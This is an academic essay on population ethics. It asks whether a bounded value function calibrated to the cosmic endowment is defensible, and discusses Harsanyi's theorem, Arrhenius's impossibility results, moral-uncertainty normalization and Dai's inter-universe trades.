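If k is 10E, the most we could have for certain is 10% of k. The function then violates ex ante Pareto in this kind of choice only when the prize is between 2 and 2.11 units. For a population of 10 billion, with k at 10^33 lives, a violation would require the prize to exceed 2 units by less than about 10^-23 of a unit. Calibration makes the violation negligible in ordinary policy, but not in a choice about how to use most of the endowment.

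The conflict is an instance of a general result. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society all rank prospects by expected utility, and society's ranking satisfies ex ante Pareto, then social value must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Cibinel notes that a similar sum follows from weaker assumptions, namely ex ante Pareto and the principle that a policy is better if it is better in every possible state of the world.

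These results are an argument for utilitarianism only if the utilities in the sum measure welfare. People's own aversion to risk can't justify the calibrated function, even if it means that an even chance of 2.1 units isn't better for them than 1 unit for certain, because the function's curvature depends on the total across everyone. If only 1% of the N people existed and they faced the same coin toss, the function would rank tossing the coin higher, though each person's prospects would be the same as before.

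Variable-value views avoid this problem when the population is fixed, which is an advantage over a function of total welfare. Ng's version multiplies average welfare by f(N), which is the same whether or not the coin is tossed, so the gamble is worth 1.05 times as much as the certain option. The limit applies to the number of people, and value stays linear in each person's welfare.

The advantage may disappear when the number of people varies. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) extends Harsanyi's result to populations of different sizes without assuming expected utility theory for either society or individuals. It derives a generalised form of total utilitarianism that ranks prospects by an expected total from two weak dominance principles, one across possible states of the world and one across people. Anyone who wants either kind of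 bound has to reject part of that argument.

### Whether shared risks matter in themselves

A defender of the calibrated function can reject ex ante Pareto on the grounds that it ignores how people's risks are related. If each of the N people tossed a separate coin, about half would win and the total would almost certainly be close to 1.05k. That total is worth 0.65k, slightly more than the certain option. Each person's odds and prizes would be the same as with the single coin, so individual prospects don't distinguish the two arrangements, but with separate coins there is practically no chance that everyone loses together.

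Economists who care about inequality give a related reason for relaxing the principle. *Assessing risky social situations* considers a case in which climate change is certain to do harm but lowers nobody's expected utility, because each person might gain or lose. An egalitarian who looks only at expected utilities would have to call it harmless while knowing that it will end in catastrophe. Critics of ex ante Pareto conclude that expected utilities leave out the inequality that results from taking risks.

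That argument doesn't support the calibrated function, and to some extent counts against it. The function favours separate coins, which produce winners and losers, over a single coin, which leaves everyone equally well off however it lands. A defender needs another reason to object to shared losses, perhaps that a loss that falls on everyone leaves nobody able to help or to start again.

This argument has some force when the shared loss is extinction. But a function of the total can't distinguish extinction from a population whose lives are all exactly neutral, so it is equally averse to both. It also applies the same aversion to people in separate galaxies who could never have helped one another. The importance of shared risk is therefore a reason to give up ex ante Pareto in some cases, but not much of a reason to replace it with this function.

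A better defence is that the alternative has serious problems too, because adding up welfare without limit brings back the contradictions that motivated a bound. With a high enough k, the violations of ex ante Pareto are small in any choice we could actually face, and the axioms of expected utility theory hold for every gamble.

### Axioms for populations of limited size

Physical limits might also make some conflicts in population ethics less important. In 2000, Arrhenius proved that no ranking based on welfare can satisfy three attractive principles while avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion and an anti-egalitarian conclusion. One of the principles is that if everyone in one population is better off than everyone in another, the first is better. The proof assumes that populations can be as large as we like.

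Arrhenius and colleagues show that the conflict disappears if most of these conditions apply only up to some maximum population. They suggest that the maximum could be 10^80, an estimate of the number of atoms in the universe, or 10^58, Bostrom's estimate of how many simulated human lives the available energy could support. They prove the result with an example theory that multiplies average welfare by a function g(n). Up to the maximum, g(n) equals n, so the theory is exactly total utilitarianism. Beyond the maximum, g(n) never decreases but has an upper bound, which avoids the original Repugnant Conclusion. The Sadistic Conclusion still follows for these larger populations, but the restricted condition doesn't apply to them.

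The bounded value function is close to a variable-value view fitted to physical limits, and it shows that such a view can be consistent. Someone drawn to total utilitarianism could use it for every practical decision and leave the ranking of impossibly large populations for later. Average utilitarians can't postpone their problem in this way, because their view implies the Sadistic Conclusion even for small populations. The function is also less useful to anyone who counts distant aliens, since the total population might then exceed the maximum it was fitted to, whatever we do.

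The smooth curves only approximate this solution. With f(n) = m(1 − e^(−n/m)) and m set to ten times the number of people we could support, adding a life with 3% of the average welfare still makes the world worse once the population reaches the number we could support. A function that is exactly linear up to the maximum avoids this.

In an appendix to the published version of *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, Arrhenius and colleagues consider requiring g to be smooth, meaning that all its derivatives are continuous. They argue that g must then be linear everywhere, which brings back the Repugnant Conclusion. This is mistaken, because a smooth function can be exactly linear up to some point and then level off. Their conclusion would follow if g had to be analytic, which roughly means that any short stretch of it determines the rest. The exponential and hyperbolic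 curves are analytic and bounded, so no stretch of either is exactly linear.

A more serious worry is that a version of the Repugnant Conclusion still arises when the number of possible lives is limited. Arrhenius and colleagues suppose that an excellent life is 100 times as good as a barely good one and that at most 10^58 lives are possible. Total utilitarianism then implies that for any excellent population smaller than 10^56, some possible population of barely good lives is better. If this is repugnant because it trades so much quality for quantity, 10^56 people are far more than enough to make it so. Arrhenius and colleagues leave open whether new impossibility theorems hold for populations of limited size.

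Cowen defends a different use of physical limits. We could refuse to compare populations above some maximum size and count every added life in full below it, rather than cap value. Whether the Repugnant Conclusion arises then depends on how good a barely good life is. Cowen thinks we can't judge this without imagining such lives in great numbers. We would go on valuing each of our children however many we had, but imagining endless mediocre hot dogs makes us value even one of them less. If barely good lives, with only potatoes and Muzak, are more like the hot dogs, we should value each so little that even the largest possible number of them is worse than fifty billion excellent lives.

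If 10^32 people could live at once, this would require a barely good life to be worth less than 1/(2 × 10^21) of an excellent one, or about a trillionth of a second of excellent life if the excellent life's value is spread evenly over 80 years. It is hard to believe that a whole life with any enjoyment in it is worth so little, or that its value should fall whenever astronomers find more stars within reach. A physical limit on population can ensure that no possible dull population is better than an excellent one that already fills much of the universe, but it barely helps when the excellent population is ten billion people.

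## Uncertainty between bounded and unbounded views

Bounded and unbounded value functions both have serious problems, so it is reasonable to be unsure which is right. Someone who is unsure still has to choose between a guaranteed utopia and a gamble on something larger. Greaves and Ord point out in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017) that if people act on the view they find most likely, and that view has only 10% of their credence, they might choose an option that they are 90% sure is much worse. Greaves and Ord prefer to treat uncertainty about value like uncertainty about facts, which means multiplying an option's value on each view by our credence in that view and adding the results.

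Averaging values across views requires a common scale. Suppose population A has 4 people with an average welfare of 50, and population B has 16 people with an average of 25. B is worse by 25 on average utilitarianism and better by 200 on total utilitarianism, so with equal credence in each, B seems better by 87.5. But multiplying all of average utilitarianism's values by a million doesn't change how that view ranks gambles, and it makes A seem better by about 12.5 million. Neither view determines which multiplier to use. Some philosophers conclude that values on different views can't be compared at all, in which case we can't average them.

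### Three views and two options

In *No easy eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill divide credence equally among three utilitarian views. The two bounded views have the same low limit on how good a world can be, but only one also limits how bad it can be.

| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
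| Bounded above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bounded above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is 0.533. A guaranteed utopia is therefore better than a 53% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, but worse than a 54% chance. This calculation assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, an assumption Moorhouse and MacAskill call an "entirely arbitrary choice".

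Other ways of matching the scales can lead to different decisions. Suppose a safe option gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. A risky option gives a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. The next table shows how much better the risky option is on each view, using four ways of matching the scales. A negative number means the safe option is better.

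| What is equal on every view | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only | Total | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best future | +0.55 | −0.17 | −1,000 | −1,000 | Safe |
| Worst to best future (range) | +0.275 | −0.085 | −0.100 | +0.090 | Risky |
| Spread of values (variance) | +1.78 | −0.40 | −1.42 | −0.04 | Safe, narrowly |
| Pairwise comparison | +5,499 | −0.17 | −1,000 | +4,499 | Risky |

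Matching by variance requires a prior, meaning a probability for each outcome before we consider any particular choice. The table uses 10% for the best future, 50% for common-sense utopia, 0.5% for the worst future and the rest for extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill also find a near tie, with the safe option slightly ahead, but the result is sensitive to the prior. The risky option is better if the worst future has a prior probability of 1%, and the safe option is clearly better if it has 0.1%. Lowering this probability reduces the spread of values on the view that treats the worst future as 10,000 times as bad as the best future is good. Dividing by that smaller spread gives the view more influence.

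Pairwise comparison matches views by what they have in common. Suffering counts without limit on both the unbounded view and the view with only a ceiling, so we can give it the same disvalue on each. The two bounded views differ only about bads, so we can give their ceilings the same value. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on the two bounded views, which is why the risky option wins by a wide margin.

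In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) defend equalizing variance as a way to give each view equal say. A view that valued every option equally would never affect a decision. The standard deviation of a view's values measures how far the view is from this indifference, so views with equal variance have equal influence in this sense.

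They reject range matching because of cases like Sophie's. She is 99% sure of a utilitarian view whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. If the ranges match, lying is as bad on the absolutist view as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one, so Sophie should tell the truth. Range matching gives too much influence to a view that sorts nearly every option into two groups. A low bound similarly groups many futures together, since it puts almost any large, flourishing civilisation near the ceiling. On a linear view, most futures have a value close to zero and a few are enormously better.

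Critics of equal say could reply that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, so if a view implies that little is at stake, we should represent it as saying so. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare.

### How the size of the universe affects the scale

A linear view doesn't use the cosmic endowment to value anything, and neither does a bound based on common sense. The endowment can still affect how someone chooses between them. Let V be the low-bounded function, rescaled so that its ceiling is 1. With equal credence in the two views, matched from extinction to the best feasible future, x utopias are worth:

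½ × x/E + ½ × V(x)

Once V has levelled off, each further utopia adds 1/(2E), so physics determines how much the linear part counts, even though neither view is calibrated. The resulting function isn't calibrated either, because its linear part has no upper bound.

Whether a larger universe favours the linear view depends on how we match the two views' scales. Suppose we can keep a guaranteed common-sense utopia, which has 80% of all possible value on the bounded view, or gamble on an ideal society around 10^22 stars, with extinction if the gamble fails. If we give the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future the same size on both views, even someone with 99% credence in the linear view should keep the utopia unless the gamble has a better than 0.8% chance of success. If we instead give one utopia the same value on both views, even someone with 99% credence in the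 bounded view should gamble if the chance of success is better than about 1 in 10^20. Greaves and Ord prove a similar result for population ethics. In several kinds of choice, as the number of lives at stake grows, averaging across views eventually gives the same ranking as total utilitarianism or a critical-level view, however low our credence in that view. They have some sympathy with readers who see this as a reason not to average across views.

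Moorhouse and MacAskill use a historical case to argue against matching by range, or by the distance between any two feasible extremes. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it absurd that, on these methods, someone choosing between options of known size should have responded by cutting the unbounded view's weight to less than a billionth of its previous value.

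Suppose astronomers think 1,000 stars are within reach, and someone with equal credence in the linear and bounded views can choose between one utopia for certain and a coin toss that gives 1,000 utopias or nothing. The coin toss is better by 0.499 of the value of the best feasible future on the linear view and worse by 0.3 on the bounded view, so they should toss the coin. Then astronomers discover that a trillion stars are within reach. The options are the same, but the advantage of the coin toss on the linear view has fallen to 5 × 10^-10. They should now choose the certain utopia unless their credence in the bounded view is below about one in 600 million.

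That is a strange reason to change one's mind, but range matching is only partly to blame. The problem comes from updating the scale whenever we learn something. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend using a fundamental prior that stays fixed, partly because someone who updates the scale may choose an option knowing they will later regret it. If the prior already allows for a much larger universe, news that we live in one doesn't change the weights under range matching. If we did update the prior, variance matching would have the same problem, because the spread of values on a linear view grows with the size of the universe.

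The premise that the news shouldn't matter is most plausible if the scale describes how views actually compare, because the number of galaxies seems irrelevant to whether a death is worse on one view than on another. The premise is less plausible if the scale is meant to divide influence fairly. After the discovery, a choice about 1,000 stars is minor on the linear view compared with everything else within reach. Someone could reasonably give that view less weight in the minor choice in return for more weight in the major ones. But range matching cuts the linear view's weight in every choice of a given size without giving it more influence over the future as a whole.

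A fixed prior can also reduce the linear view's weight before anyone has observed how large the universe is. Suppose the prior gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the universe is a billion times larger than it appears, and that extinction and the best feasible future are equally likely whatever its size. Under variance matching, including the larger possibility multiplies the standard deviation of values on the linear view by about 45 million and divides that view's weight by the same factor. If the prior gives enough probability to ever larger universes, the variance is infinite and the linear view has no influence.

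Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is greater on the unbounded view than on either bounded view, whether we match the views by variance or pairwise. With variance matching, this holds only if the prior gives very little probability to universes much larger than ours. Pairwise matching doesn't depend on a prior, but an unbounded view can then dominate even if we have low credence in it.

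### Trading influence between universes

In 2014, Wei Dai argued that people with an unbounded view might willingly give up most of their influence in a universe as small as ours. Dai imagined Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. They think the universe is equally likely to allow only 10^120 computing operations or at least 3^^^3, a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s. They agree that Tom will give Eve his entire fortune of $1 million if the universe is small, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is large.

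A dollar is worth about the same to Eve in either universe, so she gains $450,000 on average. Tom loses the same amount on average, but he receives money only where it could do vastly more good. If a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the large universe, Tom gains from the deal too.

Dai then applied this to one person's moral uncertainty, using Bostrom and Ord's model of a moral parliament. Each view sends delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain over what we should do. Before anyone knew the size of the universe, delegates for total utilitarianism would have traded their votes in small universes for votes in large ones. We now seem to live in a small one. If we act as though the delegates had made that trade, total utilitarianism should have almost no influence on us, and we should care little whether anyone uses the resources of distant galaxies.

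The same result can follow without any bargaining. Dai raised the problem again in a comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, which proposes another way of matching scales. Suppose the universe is equally likely to have size 1 or size 1 million, and we set total utilitarianism's weight so that its average stake is 1. Once we learn the size, its stake is either two millionths or 2. The author replied that we could rescale separately for each possible size, but noted that total utilitarianism would then get less weight in large universes and more in small ones. That brings back the problem with the 1920s. A scale fixed in advance keeps astronomical discoveries from changing the value of a given number of lives, but it can leave total utilitarianism with almost no influence if the universe turns out to be small.

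Dai's best argument for allowing such trades is that refusing them can leave us with a plan that is worse on every view. Before they know the size of the universe, both Tom and Eve prefer the deal to no deal. But this is only true in advance, because once Tom knows the universe is small, honouring the deal simply costs him $1 million.

Tom would have a reason to pay if he had really made a promise, but there was never a promise between our moral views. The case for paying without one relies on updateless reasoning, in which we follow the policy we would have chosen before learning which situation we are in. Dai doubted whether such reasoning is correct in general and whether it applies to humans, and later acknowledged in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* that a total utilitarian may not accept the argument.

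It is also unclear when the bargaining is supposed to happen. If the delegates bargain over one decision at a time, using what we know now, there is no large universe left to trade for. If they settle everything at the beginning, they also have to allow for us changing our minds about ethics. If we later found a convincing argument for total utilitarianism, it would be odd to ignore it because of a deal that imaginary delegates made when the view seemed less likely. The size of the universe, by contrast, is no evidence about which moral view is true.

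In a 2024 post that Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, Larks extends the idea to trades between people with different amounts of power. Someone might be unsure whether it matters most to avoid doing wrong personally or to produce the most good overall. Everyone has their own conduct to worry about, but a few people have most of the impact. On one assumption about how impact is distributed, the least influential 75% of people account for only about 38% of it. A compromise between the two views could therefore have ordinary people follow moral rules while leaders maximise total welfare.

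Larks then applies the same reasoning to possible worlds. If the accessible universe might have been infinite, supporters of aggregative views might have given up all their influence in finite worlds to control the infinite ones. Having found that our reach is finite, we should then give those views less influence. How much less depends on their supporters' bargaining power, which depends on how likely infinite worlds seemed before anyone knew any physics. The trade might also fail if infinite worlds are impossible, or if nothing we do in them makes a difference to their total value. And supporters of a linear view might not win control of the largest worlds anyway, because supporters of a view on which value grows exponentially with size would offer even more for them.

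Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that, on this approach, unbounded views should have very little influence on what we do in this world. Their conclusion that unbounded views should usually matter more therefore depends on rejecting trades of this kind.

Some of these trades are still possible, since nobody knows how dark energy will behave. Suppose there is a 1% chance that dark energy fades and our reach eventually grows 100,000-fold. If the good a dollar does grows in proportion, Tom should accept Dai's terms today, because he needs a dollar to do only 990 times as much good in the larger universe. This would be a real agreement, so the objection to honouring imaginary ones wouldn't apply. Someone with a calibrated function should refuse the same terms, because with the exponential curve and k at ten times the smaller endowment, fully using the larger universe is worth only 10.5 times as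 much as fully using the smaller one.

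## Is a physically chosen bound defensible or arbitrary?

Whether to refuse a trade like Tom's, or to use a calibrated function at all, depends on whether there is a good reason to take k from physics. The case for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Value needs some bound, because unbounded value leads to contradictions once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes.
2. Within our reach, equal amounts of good should count equally.
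3. An ethical theory needs to give sensible verdicts only in cases we might meet.
4. The bound therefore belongs just above the most good we could reach.

Any finite bound stops the contradictions, so the need for a bound doesn't determine how high it should be. Counting equal goods equally rules out a low bound. Bostrom supports counting them equally in *Infinite Ethics* by arguing that even if a hundred thousand other planets had holocausts of their own, ours would still have added just as much suffering to the world. A commenter in Tremlett's symposium made the same point by asking "who exactly is worth less than the others?" if the sum of everyone's good isn't linear.

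If value is a function of the total, no one in a group of equally happy people is worth less than the others, because removing any one of them lowers the value by the same amount. But the challenge is as strong above E as below it. People don't matter less just because their civilisation has outgrown what light from Earth can reach, so equality can't explain why the curve should bend at E. The defender has to say that the curve must bend somewhere, and that bending it beyond our reach does the least harm.

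### How sensible a theory has to be, and where

That defence relies on ignoring cases we won't meet. Bostrom describes three standards for how far a theory must fit our intuitions. The strictest rules out a theory that gives a sufficiently implausible verdict in any possible case, even a physically impossible one. A more lenient standard requires sensible advice in all at least somewhat realistic cases, including any we have a non-trivial chance of meeting. The most lenient requires only that a theory normally avoids perverse advice in the cases we are most likely to meet.

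The calibrated function fails the strictest standard. On the exponential curve with k = 10E, a civilisation guaranteed 100E should refuse a gamble that would multiply that amount by 10,000 but carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction. But every rival probably fails too, since Beckstead and Thomas proved that any theory is reckless, timid or intransitive. MacAskill told Tremlett's symposium that "we're in impossibility theorem territory" and that he had no positive view to be excited about. So failing this standard is no reason to prefer another theory.

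The middle standard is more awkward, because the defender has to say which cases are realistic. If dark energy fades, our reach could eventually grow more than 100,000-fold. Someone who gives this a 1% chance can hardly call it unrealistic, so they need the function to stay nearly linear far above the usual estimate of E. Covering every possibility with a non-trivial probability would require a threshold for "non-trivial", and in an earlier example a small change in such a threshold multiplied k by 10^8. This standard also doesn't justify letting someone die for a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27 lives. That number of lives is well within the endowment, so the defender can only reply that no real charity offers such odds.

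The least demanding standard is the most useful to the defender. An outcome can be very unlikely and still change what a theory recommends in an ordinary case. Bostrom points out that standard aggregative consequentialism fails even this standard, because in every actual decision we should give some probability to the world being infinite. Very high bounds have a similar problem. Suppose there is a 1% chance that resources are unlimited, and that we would use whatever we could reach. On the exponential curve, that possibility accounts for about 10% of the expected value if k = 10E, half if k = 100E, and 91% if k = 1,000E.

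So k shouldn't be much higher than E divided by our credence in vastly larger resources, or a possibility we think is almost certainly false will dominate ordinary planning. This is the best reason for putting the bound *just* above our reach, since the three premises alone would allow a k of 10^100 times E. With a credence of 1%, k should be between about 10E and 100E, where the lower limit keeps the function nearly linear within reach.

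The range for k is only as well supported as the credence in unlimited resources, though. If that credence is one in a trillion, k could be anything up to 10^12 times E. If it is 20%, unlimited resources account for 72% of the expected value even when k is 10E, so no scale meets both requirements.

### Where common sense would put the bound

MacAskill's main objection is that the reason to believe in a bound is common sense, which puts the bound near the scale of a solar system and gives no motivation for a cosmic one. Andreas Mogensen of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, who wrote both of the symposium's replies, suggested that value could level off high up. MacAskill accepted this "in principle" but doubted that anyone had a reason to believe it. Mogensen then offered a reason unrelated to utopias, arguing that the axioms of expected utility theory require a bound when we extend them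 in the most natural way to infinite gambles. Tremlett's page records that MacAskill agreed.

This exchange shows that someone can have a reason for a bound without sharing MacAskill's intuition about common-sense utopia, but it doesn't show that the bound should be cosmic. Anyone persuaded by the axioms still has to choose how high to set the bound, and may well use the same intuition to do it. The disagreement is then about whether to set it by the intuition that common-sense utopia is most of what we could hope for or by the intuition that equal goods count equally.

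Even with a low bound, lives count almost equally except in choices about populations vastly larger than today's. If common-sense utopia has half of all possible value on the exponential curve, k is about 7 × 10^17 century-long lives. The value of saving all 8 billion people now alive, starting from zero, is then less than one part in 100 million below its linear value. MacAskill also thought that diminishing value would weaken only "a bit" the case for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority.

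Tyler John, another guest at the symposium, imagined a view on which it is great to have 10^12 people but no better to have more, and called that "a really weird thing to have written in the stars". The same complaint applies to 7 × 10^17 lives, and to 10^33 if someone presents that number as a basic truth about value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to distrust the intuition behind a low bound. In *No easy eutopia*, they compare ideal futures to the hedonic treadmill, on which people who get what they wanted soon see more room for improvement. A society used to common-sense utopia might no longer think it close to the best possible. But they also warn that the comparison could mislead, because a future can fall far short without making anyone in it discontented. Common-sense utopia falls short of the same society around every star only in size, and nobody in a small society misses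 people who were never born. The treadmill comparison is therefore weaker evidence against a low bound than it first seems.

### Whether physics can bear on what is good

Physics affects what our actions will cause, and so what we should do, but it is harder to see why it should affect how good the results are. Suppose two identical civilisations exist in different universes. One can reach resources worth E, while the other, where dark energy is weaker, can reach resources worth 100E. Each can produce half of E for certain or take a 55% chance of producing E, with extinction otherwise. If each sets k at its own endowment and uses the exponential curve, the first should refuse the gamble and the second should accept it, even though the odds and the lives at stake are the same.

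A defender could say that the two civilisations differ in what else they might achieve, so half of E is a large achievement for one and a small one for the other. We often judge people's efforts this way. A village that builds one good school may have done as much as anyone could ask of it, while a rich country that built only one would have failed. But this judges how well people used their opportunities, and the children in the two schools benefit equally.

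Physics alone can't supply E. Astronomers can estimate stars and joules, but E is an amount of good. Whether simulated minds have experiences changes the estimate by a factor of 10^15, and how good the best experiences can be might change it further. According to *No easy eutopia*, the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described a few seconds of bliss during his epilepsy as worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill take both remarks as hyperbole, but they also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second.

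Suppose the best use of a star does 1,000 times as much good as a common-sense utopia around it. E is then 1,000 times larger than it would be if the utopia were the best use, and k has to rise with it. A civilisation that built such a utopia in every reachable star system would have achieved only a thousandth of the endowment. So even a scale based on physics depends partly on a disputed view about what makes lives go well.

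### A limit on value or a rule for choosing

Using physics to set the bound would be easier to justify if the bound were a rule for making decisions. Bostrom divides aggregative theories into components that we can change separately. An aggregation rule combines the value of a world's parts into a total, and a selection rule uses the result to determine which acts are right. We could put the bound in the aggregation rule, so that the last galaxies add less value, or we could leave value linear and put the bound in the selection rule, so that we only choose as if they added less.

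A bounded selection rule doesn't require us to believe that people become less important once there are enough of them. A rule for choosing can also reasonably depend on what the chooser is able to do. We could revise the rule's scale as we learned more, as engineers revise safety margins, without saying that the value of anyone's life had changed.

However, this version loses much of the original argument for a bound. The contradictions arise when we rank gambles as better or worse. If linear value still determines that ranking, the contradictions remain, and the selection rule only stops us from acting on them. The defender could avoid them by saying that goodness ranks only outcomes that are certain, and that there is no further fact about which gambles are better. But the rule for choosing between gambles would then need its own justification, and staying nearly linear up to E is only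 one of many possible policies.

A bounded aggregation rule has a different drawback. Someone thinking only of their own interests can decline Pascal's wager by saying that they don't want heaven infinitely much. Bostrom argues that aggregative ethics can't give this reply, because it takes the value of a world to be the aggregate of the values of its parts. A world with infinitely many good enough parts must then be infinitely good. A bounded function of the total makes that world's value finite, so adopting one means abandoning aggregation in Bostrom's sense. It leaves only the weaker claim that, among finite worlds we could have for certain, more total good is always better.

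Some people object to both versions on the grounds that a utility function isn't "up for grabs". Decision theory is supposed to help us get what we care about, and shouldn't tell us to care about less of it. If someone cares as much about the trillionth life as about the first, they can treat the paradoxes as a fault in expected utility theory.

There are two good answers. First, many people have inconsistent intuitions about adding up lives, so they have no utility function to preserve. Second, people can say that their utility is unbounded, but hardly anyone makes decisions as if it were. Someone who did would have to plan around the possibility of nearly reversible computers that run almost forever, then around larger universes in which such computers did even more, and so on. Each possibility would be less likely than the last but seem more important, with no obvious place to stop.

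But if k has to reflect what we care about, we can't discover it through astronomy either. MacAskill notes in *Better Futures* that someone who doubts there are objective moral facts can read "the correct moral view" as the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. Reflection might lead one person to a bound near the scale of a solar system and another to no bound at all. If there are objective moral facts, it would be a strange coincidence if the limit of value fell just beyond the limit of our reach. Calibration suits people who care almost equally about every reachable life and, if they must give something up, would rather give up the importance of lives they could never affect.

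### Other anchors

Several other facts could set the scale. The table gives k in lives of a century where a figure is possible.

| Anchor | Rough scale | Why value might level off there |
|---|---|---|
| One nervous system | One person | Neurons can fire only so fast |
| Humanity today | 8 billion lives | Shared values are a bargain among living people |
| Common-sense utopia | 7 × 10^17 lives | It already seems at least half as good as possible |
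| Variety | Unknown | Near-copies of existing lives add little |
| Cosmic endowment | 10^37 to 10^73 lives | Our choices can't produce more |

*A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) argues that because neurons fire at limited rates, the value a person feels should stop rising at some point. This might justify a ceiling on how good one person's experience can be, but it doesn't limit how many people can have such experiences. The paper compares this ceiling to people's numbness to disasters that kill enormous numbers of people. It also says that our moral intuitions are poorly calibrated to deaths on that scale, so the numbness looks more like a mistake than a guide to value.

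*A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* also reports Martin's 2008 objection that any limit on utility is subjective, because it would differ between people and circumstances, and some people want more money however much they have. The endowment has an advantage here, because two people who agree about what makes a life good and about the physics will get the same E, however much more they want.

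A bound near the current size of humanity has a more interesting rationale. If each of us cares deeply about perhaps 150 people, and impartial morality is the bargain that people like us would strike, then our shared concern might level off at around the number of people in the bargain. This would explain why the bound looks arbitrary when we mistake the bargain for any one person's values.

It is also very restrictive. On the exponential curve with k at 8 billion lives, no future population, however large, could be worth more than 1.6 times as much as the people alive today. The same reasoning in 1800, when there were about a billion people, would have made k an eighth as large. The bargain also leaves out future people, even though the dispute is about how much they matter.

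Variety is the only anchor that makes large populations matter less because of what the extra lives are like. David Manheim pointed out in Tremlett's symposium that a limited number of people could then come close to exhausting the possible value. But there is no reason to expect the number of importantly different lives to match the number of lives the affectable universe can support. If value levels off because of variety, k should come from a theory of which differences matter, and the endowment determines only whether we could ever get close to the limit.

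### When the estimate changes

Whatever its rationale, a scale based on an estimate may need revising. Suppose a civilisation believes its endowment is E and sets k = E. It has to choose between producing E for certain and a 10% chance of producing 50E, with extinction otherwise. Astronomers then discover that the endowment is really 100E, and the civilisation resets k to match. On the exponential curve, the two options are worth:

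| Scale | E for certain | 10% chance of 50E |
|---|---|---|
| k = E | 0.63E | 0.10E |
| k = 100E | 0.995E | 3.9E |

The civilisation prefers the certain E before the discovery and the gamble afterwards. The discovery might well have changed its view of whether anyone could deliver 50E, but we have held the chance of that fixed at 10%, so its preference changes only because the scale does.

By the earlier civilisation's values, the gamble is only as good as producing 0.105E for certain, so it would sacrifice up to 89% of the guaranteed good to stop its successors from gambling. Even if it thought there was only a 1% chance of the discovery, it should be willing to give up about 1.4% of E in advance to bind them. If E comes from 20 billion galaxies, that is the output of about 290 million of them. The later civilisation would give up resources to be free of the commitment.

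An outsider could profit from the change. A civilisation that starts with the gamble would pay a fee to exchange it for the certain E, then pay another after the discovery to get the gamble back, leaving it where it began but two fees poorer. The evidence about dark energy has already strengthened and weakened several times, so a civilisation that reset k with every new result might do this repeatedly.

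A higher initial scale doesn't remove the problem. With k at 10E, the gamble in the table is already slightly better than the certain E. But if the gamble is instead a 5% chance of 50E, the certain E is better at first, and the gamble becomes better if the civilisation raises k to 1,000E after the discovery.

Fixing k permanently would prevent these reversals, but it would make the function depend on an old estimate. Before the 1920s, astronomers underestimated the affectable universe by a factor of more than a billion, so ten times their estimated endowment would have been at most about 200 galaxies' worth of good. With k fixed at 200 galaxies' worth, on the exponential curve, 1,000 flourishing galaxies would have 99.3% of all possible value, and the other 20 billion would barely matter. Our estimate could be just as wrong. There is also no principled reason to use the estimate from the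 year somebody happened to fix k.

Another option is to define k by the endowment's true size. The earlier civilisation would then agree in advance that its successors should take the gamble if the endowment is 100E, and neither would want to bind the other. But this gives each possible universe its own scale, so either the largest universes dominate our plans or the same life is worth less in a larger universe.

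Fixing k with a wide margin and using a curve that levels off slowly looks the least bad of these options. It avoids spending resources to reverse our own decisions, and the slow curve limits the damage if the estimate was too low. With k at 200 galaxies, the hyperbolic curve gives 1,000 galaxies 83% of all possible value, leaving 17% for everything beyond them. Equal goods would still be valued very unequally, so the function would no longer serve the purpose of calibration.

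### A reach that depends on our choices

Our choices can also change the endowment. Travelling faster could increase the number of galaxies we reach nearly a thousandfold, while waiting 10 billion years would leave only about a fifth of them reachable. So "the most good we could reach" may depend on the choices that the value function is supposed to help us make.

If k followed our actual capabilities, we could improve the world without benefiting anyone. Suppose a civilisation has produced E, with k = E, and then builds faster ships that extend its reach to 100E but never launches them. Resetting k to 100E raises the value of what it already has from 0.63E to 0.995E, a 57% increase, even though no one's life has changed.

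If we instead rescale the function so that its upper bound is always the same, a civilisation could wait 10 billion years, fill the fifth of the affectable universe it could still reach, and achieve as much value as if it had left at once and filled all of it.

We could avoid both results by defining the endowment as the most anyone starting now could produce, travelling at light speed and using the best technology that physics allows. Later choices wouldn't affect this figure. But nobody knows what the best possible technology is, and the middle and high estimates of E differ by 18 orders of magnitude because they make different assumptions about it. A scale based on the theoretical limit might also be so far above anything we could realistically achieve that the bound would hardly constrain us.

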